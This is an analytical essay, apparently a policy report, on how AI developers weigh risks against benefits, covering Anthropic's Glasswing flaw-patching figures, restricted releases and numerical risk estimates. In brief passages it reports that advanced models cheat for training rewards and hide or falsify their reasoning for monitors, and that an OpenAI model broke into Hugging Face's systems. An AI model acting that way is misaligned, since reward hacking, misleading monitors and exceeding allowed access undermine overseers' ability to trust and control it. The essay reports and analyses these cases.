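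### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The main benefit that Anthropic claimed for the restricted release was safer software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, cites a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. As of 2 November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to project maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

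Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. This figure includes every fix that maintainers released after Anthropic's report, whether or not they replied. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compares the two counts and points out that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. He adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which might explain its sharp tone but does not make its numbers wrong.

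The choice of count makes a larger difference to the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) objects that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the dashboard's total at 421 patches in September, and that total rose by 208 over the same period, so fixing was slow but had not come close to stopping.

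Maintainers were still falling behind on patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. The share patched had doubled by November, but the number of reports without a patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Not all of those reports describe real dangers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

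Outside security firms have reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 flaws that Anthropic's models have flagged, so critics can exaggerate in the other direction by comparing the 217 fixes with the full total, which gives a rate of 0.6%. The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed as real, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company is short of people to check the rest.

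The ledger also excludes flaws that partners fix in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger's total and over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is some of the better evidence that the restricted model achieved something a public one could not. But the dashboard includes flaws found by other Claude models, so Mythos Preview did not find all the flaws behind the 629 patches. Anthropic also reported in May that business customers had used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those customers were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, a bottleneck that a more powerful model does not remove.

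None of these counts measures how many attacks the project prevented, and even a released patch protects only the people who install it. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody reported to maintainers.

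### Between release and refusal

Most safety frameworks describe a choice between going ahead and holding back, but a developer can also decide who gets a model. The invented release from the earlier sections has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and $50 billion of benefits. Suppose that all the risk comes from misuse by customers, and that limiting the model to 200 vetted organisations divides the risk by twenty and keeps a tenth of the benefits, or $5 billion. The chance of catastrophe falls to 1 in 200,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 100,000. Refusing to release the model would also meet the limit, but would lose the $5 billion.

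A developer that only weighs expected benefits against expected harm would still prefer the general release, which is worth about $49 billion after subtracting the expected loss, compared with just under $5 billion for the restricted release. Restriction is therefore most attractive to a developer that has a fixed limit on risk or does not trust its estimate of the risk. Anthropic had no numerical limit in April, but its statement that adequate safeguards did not exist had much the same effect as one.

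Restriction also changes who benefits. Partners can search their own code, and their users get safer products. People who use open-source software gain from the patches without needing access. A small company with its own software and a government outside the programme get much less. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was still about to join in June, nearly two months after the American technology companies. Anthropic chose the partners, several of which are its competitors or large customers, and did not publish a method for ranking applicants.

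The risks fall on a different group. Restricting the release makes everyone safer from criminals who might have used the model, but people whose software nobody has scanned are still exposed, like everyone else, if someone steals the model or a partner's employee misuses it. Anthropic's reports also burden volunteer maintainers, some of whom asked the company to send them more slowly. A developer that counts only total benefits and total risk would miss how these benefits, risks and burdens are distributed.

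The head start also shrinks with time. OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level less than five months after Glasswing began, and OpenAI similarly restricted the model's cyber abilities. If a less careful developer had reached that level instead, thousands of reported flaws would still have been unpatched.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Model 2, the internal system in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is an extreme case of restriction because only the company uses it. Axios describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos 5, though by less than Mythos improved on Opus 4.6. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains for its own research and does not intend to release. It did not say that the model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete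 tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

By November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees had begun to treat restricting models to internal use as a safety measure. Many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Training that rewards success also teaches models to cheat for the reward, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit only through products in areas such as science and mathematics.

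The sources are anonymous and Mills does not say what share of employees agree with them, so the report is better evidence of a serious dispute than of a majority view. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage.

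Anthropic's reply identifies the weakness of the internal-only proposal, which is that a model can cause harm without being released. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, had not been released. Suppose half the risk from the hypothetical release comes from customers and half from the model acting on its own inside the company. Keeping the model internal would halve the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, still five times the limit of 1 in 100,000, and would give up most of the direct benefits to the public.

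## The kinds of benefit that developers name

Developers cite seven main kinds of benefit to justify their work on frontier AI. Each kind needs different evidence. Several come mostly from AI in general, so one more release may add little to them. A model that stays inside a company does little for the public directly, but its developer can still claim other benefits for it, such as safety research or a lead over a careless rival.

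| Benefit | Evidence that would show it | Where it mostly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Use by customers, economic growth | Gains compared with what people achieve using the best existing model | AI in general, plus a release's improvement on rivals |
| Science and medicine | Confirmed discoveries, and treatments that reach patients sooner | AI in general |
| Defence against AI-assisted attacks | Attacks that fail because defenders had the model | A single release, if defenders get it before attackers have an equal |
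| Safety research | Useful methods that weaker models could not have yielded | Access to a frontier model, released or not |
| Influence on policy and industry practice | Laws or safeguards that others would not otherwise have adopted | A company's standing, built up over many releases |
| A lead over careless or hostile rivals | A measured gap, and a safer outcome because of it | The leader's best models, released or not |
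| Openness | Discoveries that outsiders could make only by inspecting or modifying a model | An open release, unless a comparable open model already exists |

### Users, science and defence

Some of the largest claims come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could greatly accelerate economic growth and cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years.

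Developers' announcements tend to support claims of economic benefit with individual cases, such as a job at Stripe that Fable 5 finished in a day instead of the two months a human team would have needed. To show what the release added, Anthropic would have to compare Fable 5 with the best model Stripe could already use. If that model would have needed three days, the release saved two days.

Revenue is broader evidence of benefit, since customers rarely keep paying for something useless. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. But the $30 trillion is a forecast of possible sales, and Anthropic would take some of those sales from competitors.

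Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the fullest case for scientific benefits. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests skill more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that AI could provide this talent. He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

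He also expects the pace of cell growth, a frequent lack of good data, and years-long clinical trials to slow this down. His argument is about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, so it gives less support to less capable models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of its drug-design work about ten times faster. This is an encouraging early sign, but the model launched in June 2026 and has not had time to bring a new drug through trials. Mathematics does not need clinical trials and is further along. OpenAI's models have already resolved open problems.

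On defence, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The evidence is incomplete, because Project Glasswing has counted flaws and patches but not the attacks they prevented. Still, defence is the benefit that can most plausibly be credited to an individual model. A model is worth far more to defenders if they get it two months before attackers have an equally capable one than if they get it two months after. This favours giving defenders early access, as Glasswing did.

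### Research, influence, leads and openness

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons to do safety research on the most capable models. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to know how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic acknowledges a difficult trade-off, because safety research could itself speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

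Other researchers use the results. Anthropic reports that its paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training models with a written set of principles, received more than 1,000 citations in 2025. It is harder to show that the research requires the next model. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the models of the day was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers already have plenty to study without the next model, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

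The research also does not require a public launch. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and prioritized safety research over releasing it. A developer could give outside researchers access to a model without releasing it to the public. A public release does bring in outside researchers, and Anthropic estimates that the equivalent of dozens of them, working full time, are looking for serious misalignment in its deployed models at any moment.

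Frontier developers create some of the problems they then study. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that it accidentally let several models' written reasoning influence their training rewards, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic believes it made Mythos Preview harder to monitor. Publishing the mistake helps other developers avoid it, but an honest account of that benefit would subtract the harm the mistake caused.

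Amodei claims that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI transparency, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, in which Amodei made both claims. To measure Anthropic's share of the credit, someone would need to know what legislators would have passed without Anthropic's involvement.

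A company's access to lawmakers benefits the public only if the company uses it to ask for good laws, and it can also do harm. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that people assume a bill a company circulates is what the company is asking for.

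Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Even if he is right, that rarely justifies a particular release. If OpenAI and Google are only weeks behind Anthropic, the United States keeps nearly the same lead without Anthropic's newest model. A release may even shrink that lead, because foreign rivals can train on the model's outputs. Amodei thinks American developers could slow down together without giving up the country's lead. For a lead over careless domestic rivals to justify a release, the leader must also use it to improve safety at some point, and a company that always releases as soon as it can to stay ahead never does.

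The argument that openness is a benefit comes mainly from Meta, and outsiders do learn from open models. Ivanov, for example, used them to study perplexity and could not be sure that the results applied to closed models. But a developer can claim this benefit only for models it releases openly. That excludes models like Muse Spark, which Meta released only inside its own products.

### How the counting goes wrong

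Developers can easily take credit for benefits that customers would soon have got from a competitor. Amodei writes that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable because powerful market forces drive them, and that this is a reason to talk more about the risks, which people can still change. Suppose the invented release from the earlier sections produces its $50 billion of benefits evenly over a year, and a rival would launch an equally good model three months later. The release then adds only about $12.5 billion. Anthropic's February Risk Report avoids this mistake by leaving out the benefits of the industry as a whole.

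It is worse to subtract rivals' contribution from the risk but not from the benefits. For example, two companies might release near-identical models on the same day that together bring $60 billion of benefits and a 1% chance that someone misuses one to cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the world would be better off with neither model. If only one company released its model, most of the other's customers and criminals would use that one instead, so the benefits would still be $58 billion and the chance of catastrophe 0.97%.

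Each company now says that its technology brings $60 billion of benefits. Each adds, correctly, that its own release raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.03 percentage points, an expected loss of $3 billion. Both releases therefore seem to pass, with benefits twenty times the expected loss. Together, the companies have claimed $120 billion of benefits, twice the actual total, and accepted responsibility for only $6 billion of a $100 billion expected loss.

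Either consistent method gives the opposite answer:

- Counting only what one release adds, the benefit is $2 billion and the expected loss is $3 billion.
- Counting everything, the benefit is $60 billion and the expected loss is $100 billion.

However, consistency is not always enough. Suppose competition between the companies lowers prices, so that the second model adds $4 billion of benefits instead of $2 billion, while the totals for the pair stay the same. Each company can then truthfully say that its release does more good than harm, given that the other company releases too, even though the pair still does $40 billion more harm than good. A company that cannot affect its rival should use marginal figures, but a regulator that can stop both companies needs the totals.

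Most of the benefits of a delayed model still arrive, so counting them all as lost is a different mistake. Some people do miss the benefit entirely because they die before it arrives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured just a few years later. In the earlier example of a diagnostic model, a six-month delay led to 10,000 deaths that the model would have prevented, but the model would still save lives after its release.

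Even this may overstate the loss from delay, because people keep working with older models in the meantime. Suppose designing a drug takes twelve months with an old model and six with a new one. If the new model arrives three months late, the designers have already done a quarter of the work. The rest takes four and a half months, so they finish only six weeks later than if the model had arrived on time.

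The last error is to count the company's own survival as a public benefit. Anthropic writes that if it stopped being a frontier company, it would lose a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good. According to thezvi, Anthropic's list of benefits in August included being the most successful company while acting responsibly. But the benefit of a company's survival is only the good it goes on to do, minus the good its staff and investors would have done elsewhere, so counting both the survival and the research the company funds counts the same good twice.

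### Does a careful developer change what its rivals do?

These calculations assume that a developer's choices don't affect how its rivals behave. Amodei's best reply is that a developer can influence its rivals, and he calls his strategy for doing so a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented staff, and detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Amodei asks candidates who join because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

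If he is right, this effect could outweigh everything else in the account. In the two-company example, suppose one company is careful and its conduct persuades the other to adopt a safeguard that halves the 1% chance of catastrophe. That removes $50 billion of expected loss, compared with the $2 billion or $4 billion that the careful company's model adds for customers. Because the effect could be so large, it should have better evidence behind it than any other benefit on the list.

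There is some evidence that a careful developer can influence others. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published their own by May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. The evidence that a developer has to be in the lead to have this influence is weaker, because most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model at the time.

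Whether Anthropic has to lead matters because Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Calvin criticised Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better, and he now writes that the Race to the Top also works from behind, though less powerfully. If a developer six months behind the leader kept most of its influence, it could stop pushing the frontier forward with little loss of safety, but Amodei would have a much stronger case for staying in front if most of that influence disappeared.

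In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists choices that cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced some of these decisions. The list is decent evidence of sincerity, but it does not show that OpenAI or Google acted differently because of these choices.

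Some events in 2026 fit the theory poorly. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities, and an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it alone kept going. A month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and gave the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons. In this case, OpenAI's accident seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour at least as much as Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI.

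Anthropic could also influence rivals to weaken their commitments. It dropped its promise to pause in February, and Meta dropped a similar promise in April. Nothing shows that Meta was following Anthropic, but anyone who credits Anthropic when rivals adopt safeguards after it does should also consider whether it influences them to abandon promises.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public criticism published before Anthropic's share sale, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Amodei would probably agree that a reputation for safety attracts people, since his theory depends on it. But he thinks rivals respond by becoming safer, while the critics think the reputation mainly helps Anthropic race. Karpf adds that Amodei is proposing how to slow the race while running the company that is winning it.

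A developer could test the theory by predicting which practices rivals will copy and by when. Embedded evaluators would be a good case. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and it has since begun working with some. A White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. The theory gains support if OpenAI and Google DeepMind grant the same access before any law requires it and there is evidence from their staff or records that they followed Anthropic's example, and it loses some if they have not granted that access after a year or two.

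The test also needs a comparison with safety methods from universities and non-profits, which companies adopt too. If they adopt those just as quickly, being at the frontier adds little. Researchers could also check whether rivals copied Anthropic faster in 2026, when it was near the front, than in 2023, when it was behind. The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November offers a more immediate test, because its rivals now have to choose between holding back too and trying to win its customers.

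## Whether any framework states a numerical trade-off

Neither the EU Code nor any of the developers' frameworks states a numerical trade-off between risk and benefit, such as HSE's £1 million per death prevented. Their numbers describe how bad a harm would be, what a model can do, or how it behaves in tests. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report came closest to providing a more useful number by estimating the chance that someone develops and uses a new kind of chemical or biological weapon.

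### Sizes of harm, abilities and test scores

| Document | Figures | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Size of harm |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI progress at twice its normal pace, or AI that replaces the research staff at no more than about five times the cost | Ability |
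| Meta's 2026 framework | Safe answers to at least 80% of weapons questions, or 40% under attack | Behaviour in tests |
| xAI's August 2025 framework | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Behaviour in tests |
| EU Code of Practice | A range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros, as an example | Format for an estimate of risk |
| Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, Seoul commitments | No figure for harm, risk or benefit | Nothing |

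OpenAI's definition of severe harm comes close to an exchange rate, because it treats thousands of deaths as equivalent to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If those mean 5,000 deaths and $300 billion, one death is equivalent to $60 million. OpenAI almost certainly didn't intend this calculation. The definition also compares one harm with another, so it doesn't indicate how much benefit would justify either. A footnote in Anthropic's February Risk Report has the same limitation. According to the footnote, if AI sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the other catastrophic risks.

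Measures of a model's ability are more precise but less directly tied to the decision. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test of creative biological engineering, against 0.14 for people with doctorates. In a separate trial, experts using the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus made an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the dangerous level of ability. The first result looks alarming and the second reassuring, but Anthropic gave no formula for converting such scores into its "low" rating for novel weapons. It acknowledged that this threat is "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations".

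The same gap exists for automated research. thezvi reports that Anthropic's internal Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of the problems in CoBench, a test Anthropic built from its own past technical problems. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. An outsider can use these scores to judge roughly how far away that ability is, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe becomes once a model has it.

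In August, Anthropic gave a formula for misalignment risk. It divides the risk into types and multiplies three terms for each: the probability that this type of misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic fills in the terms with words rather than numbers. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 90%, while another takes them to mean 1 in 100 and 60%. If both assume the same expected harm, the second reader's risk estimate is forty times the first's. thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would measure the terms.

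Anthropic has come close to weighing risk and benefit for one safeguard. In February its strongest filters covered only known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that extending the filters to every use that might help with novel weapons could seriously harm society by holding back life sciences research, and that it was not clear whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. Four months later it released Fable 5 with filters that redirect most questions about biology and chemistry. The new model was more capable, which may fully explain the change. But Anthropic had given no figure for the lost research or the risk, so outsiders can't tell how much its weighing of the two had changed.

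### Multiplying out the weapons estimate

The August estimate concerns well-resourced groups, such as state programmes, that might develop a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. In February Anthropic wrote only that each step towards such a catastrophe was plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely". In August, according to thezvi, it gave a range for each step:

- Each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt.
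- Each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing the weapon.
- If an attempt succeeds, the chance that someone uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5–20% per decade.

At the low end, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 gives a chance of 1 in 200,000 per actor. At the high end, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade is exactly ten times higher at both ends, so the calculation appears to assume ten actors. This assumption affects the result as much as any of the three steps. With thirty actors, the upper figure would be about 1 in 17.

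Anthropic also says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which puts the damage from COVID-19 in the tens of trillions. Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much harm. If COVID-19 did $20 trillion in damage, that would be at least $200 trillion. At the upper estimate of 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, the expected loss would be at least $400 billion a year. At the lower estimate, it would be at least $1 billion a year.

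It is hard to choose a figure between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 because two reasonable methods give answers that differ almost fourfold. Multiplying the midpoints of the three ranges (5.5%, 5.5% and 12.5%) together, and then by ten actors, gives about 1 in 260 per decade. Taking the midpoint between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 on a logarithmic scale gives 1 in 1,000.

thezvi thinks Anthropic's figures are too low. He would expect large nations to attempt such a weapon much more often if they believed they could succeed, and he calls the chance of use "crazy low", especially for accidents. Anthropic's February report gives some support to the first objection, because it cites credible evidence that secret chemical and biological weapons programmes are operating. If even one of them is already trying to build a weapon of this kind, its chance of an attempt is 100%, and the remaining two steps give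 a risk of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50. That one programme could then pose as much risk as Anthropic's upper estimate for all ten actors. The existing programmes may have more modest aims, in which case Anthropic's figure could still be right.

The steps also depend on one another. A group is more likely to try if it expects to succeed, so AI help could plausibly double both the chance of success and the number of attempts, which would quadruple the risk.

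### How much a model adds

A developer can't weigh a model's benefits against its risks without knowing how much risk the model adds. Anthropic's estimate covers the total danger from the ten groups and doesn't separate out AI's contribution. For Mythos 5 without safeguards, Anthropic describes that contribution only in words, as significant help.

The August report cites a study in which models from 2025 gave an uplift of 1.42 times. If this multiplied every actor's chance of success, it would raise the upper estimate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 35. If it also multiplied the chance of an attempt, the risk would double to 1 in 25. But the study measured how much AI helps people with tasks, which may have little to do with whether they end up with a weapon. thezvi points out that a group might be stuck on one step. Working 42% faster on everything else wouldn't help that group, but one good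 answer about the missing step could let it succeed.

Records of actual misuse might eventually help. Anthropic's (2026) September threat intelligence report describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Such records are also more useful for fraud, which happens constantly, than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

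GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an example of a numerical estimate of added risk, though for lone attackers rather than well-resourced groups. The estimate combines historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts based on similar events. In the paper's main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps with planning an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm.

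These figures imply that the average epidemic in the model kills about 1.4 million people (12,000 deaths divided by an increase of 0.85 percentage points) and that each death costs about $8 million ($100 billion divided by 12,000 deaths). The frameworks lack this kind of exchange rate, which would let a developer compare the added risk with benefits measured in dollars. The result covers AI systems in general, so a developer would still have to work out its own AI model's share. GovAI also finds that safeguards could greatly reduce the risk, and that the damage would be higher if AI helped people discover new viruses.

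Koessler and colleagues recommend using such models cautiously. Companies would set limits on risk, use those limits to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds for decisions, because capabilities are easier to estimate than risk. Suppose a developer will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of such an epidemic. If the relationship in GovAI's scenario is linear, the developer can let its model raise the share of capable graduates by about 1.2 percentage points. It could test the model on graduates and strengthen the safeguards if the share rose by more than that.

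The test is the weak point, because a trial would probably need more than a thousand participants to detect a difference of 1.2 percentage points, and few companies run trials that large. The straight-line relationship is also a guess. Still, the developer would have explained why its threshold is 1.2 points and not 5, which no current framework does for its own thresholds.

Anthropic has twice concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it has not put a value on the benefits either. If a model raised the risk in the weapons estimate by half, the damage figures above would imply an added expected loss of between $500 million and $200 billion a year. Benefits of $50 billion a year would far exceed the low end of that range but fall well short of the high end. In this example, a better estimate of the benefits would settle the comparison only if they turned out to be outside that range.

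### How much weight a catastrophe deserves

Even with good figures for added risk and benefits, a developer would still have to decide how to compare deaths with money, and the end of humanity with faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers already place on a life, around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones finds that if the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP each year to reduce it could be justified. For comparison, he estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

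At this rate, the hypothetical release from the earlier sections would fail if its 1 in 10,000 chance were of everyone's death instead of a $10 trillion loss. Avoiding that risk would be worth $1,000 to each person, or $340 billion for the roughly 340 million Americans alone, far more than the release's $50 billion of benefits.

This calculation counts only people who are alive now. It also takes a value that economists usually derive from small risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, and applies it to a large one. Nobody can pay several times their income to avoid a large risk, so scaling the value in proportion to the risk stops making sense well before the risk reaches 100%.

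An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In its simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off and keeping the gains. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in it. Jones starts from a value of six times annual consumption.

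That value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's:

- With a risk aversion of 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* times consumption. This reaches ten when ln *c* is 4, after 40 years of growth. People are then about 55 times richer, and the chance of extinction along the way is about 33%.
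- With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times consumption. This reaches ten when *c* is 11/7, so society should stop after about four and a half years. People are 57% richer, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

The technology is the same in both cases, but changing one number describing human preferences lowers the acceptable chance of extinction from 1 in 3 to about 1 in 25. The second assumption also limits how much good consumption can do, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

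Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. This makes medical benefits more important to the argument than economic growth. A developer that cites both without saying how much of each it expects has left out information that could decide whether the risk is acceptable. The model also represents a single choice made for all of humanity. A company that weighs growth against catastrophe is applying some degree of risk aversion on behalf of people who never chose it, even if it never states the number.

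### The dispute over quantification

The main objection to numbers is false precision. The two ends of Anthropic's weapons estimate differ by a factor of 400, but an executive or journalist may remember only "0.2% a year". A company can also manipulate an estimate without telling an obvious lie. The weapons calculation has four inputs, including the number of actors. A company could halve each one, defend every change separately, and lower the result to a sixteenth.

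A calculation also omits any risk that nobody thought to include. thezvi makes this objection to the eight routes to disaster that Anthropic considers for misalignment. A company that can handle all eight may still be unprepared for a ninth. For biological weapons, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that inadequate benchmarks and too much faith in tacit knowledge (skills learned only through practice) may create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If this warning is right, an assessor who relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier will underestimate an attacker's chance of success, and a precise figure may make the mistake more convincing.

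These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but most apply to words too. When Anthropic changed its February rating of the weapons risk from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell whether its estimate had risen by a tenth or tenfold. An assessor can also stretch "low" further than a number without anyone noticing.

The best argument for numbers is that people can challenge the assumptions behind them. thezvi's response to Anthropic's August report illustrates this. On misalignment, where the rating is a word, he can say only that he would be inclined to call the risk "medium" and that, without strict definitions, the conclusion is "kind of vibey". On novel weapons, he can name the steps he disputes, say which way each is wrong, and ask how many actors Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic could answer any of these points with evidence.

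An outside review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in the staff survey behind its February rating for automated research. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It could find the error because the survey answers could be counted. If Anthropic had written only that its staff were sceptical, the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed.

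Numbers also allow comparisons with other fields. Anthropic's upper estimate for novel weapons, about 1 in 500 per year, is ten times HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic's covers the risk from every group in the world and AI accounts for only part of that risk. But a regulator who saw them side by side would have reason to ask about the gap, which would not be visible if the risk were described only as "low".

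Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. He was answering a question about the destruction of humanity, but "really, really badly" might cover much more than that, and the report doesn't break the estimate into steps that readers could dispute. The figure covers the whole future of AI, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's "low" ratings for its present models. It does suggest that the company is more cautious about giving numbers in formal documents than elsewhere.

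A developer that distrusts its own estimate of risk could instead publish a break-even probability. The invented release has $50 billion of benefits and a possible loss of $10 trillion, so on a simple comparison it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 200. The developer would only have to defend the claim that the true probability is comfortably below that, rather than an exact estimate. It could still exaggerate the benefits, but it would have to publish a figure for them, and critics could recalculate the break-even probability with their own.

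## Who assesses the risk and who decides to proceed

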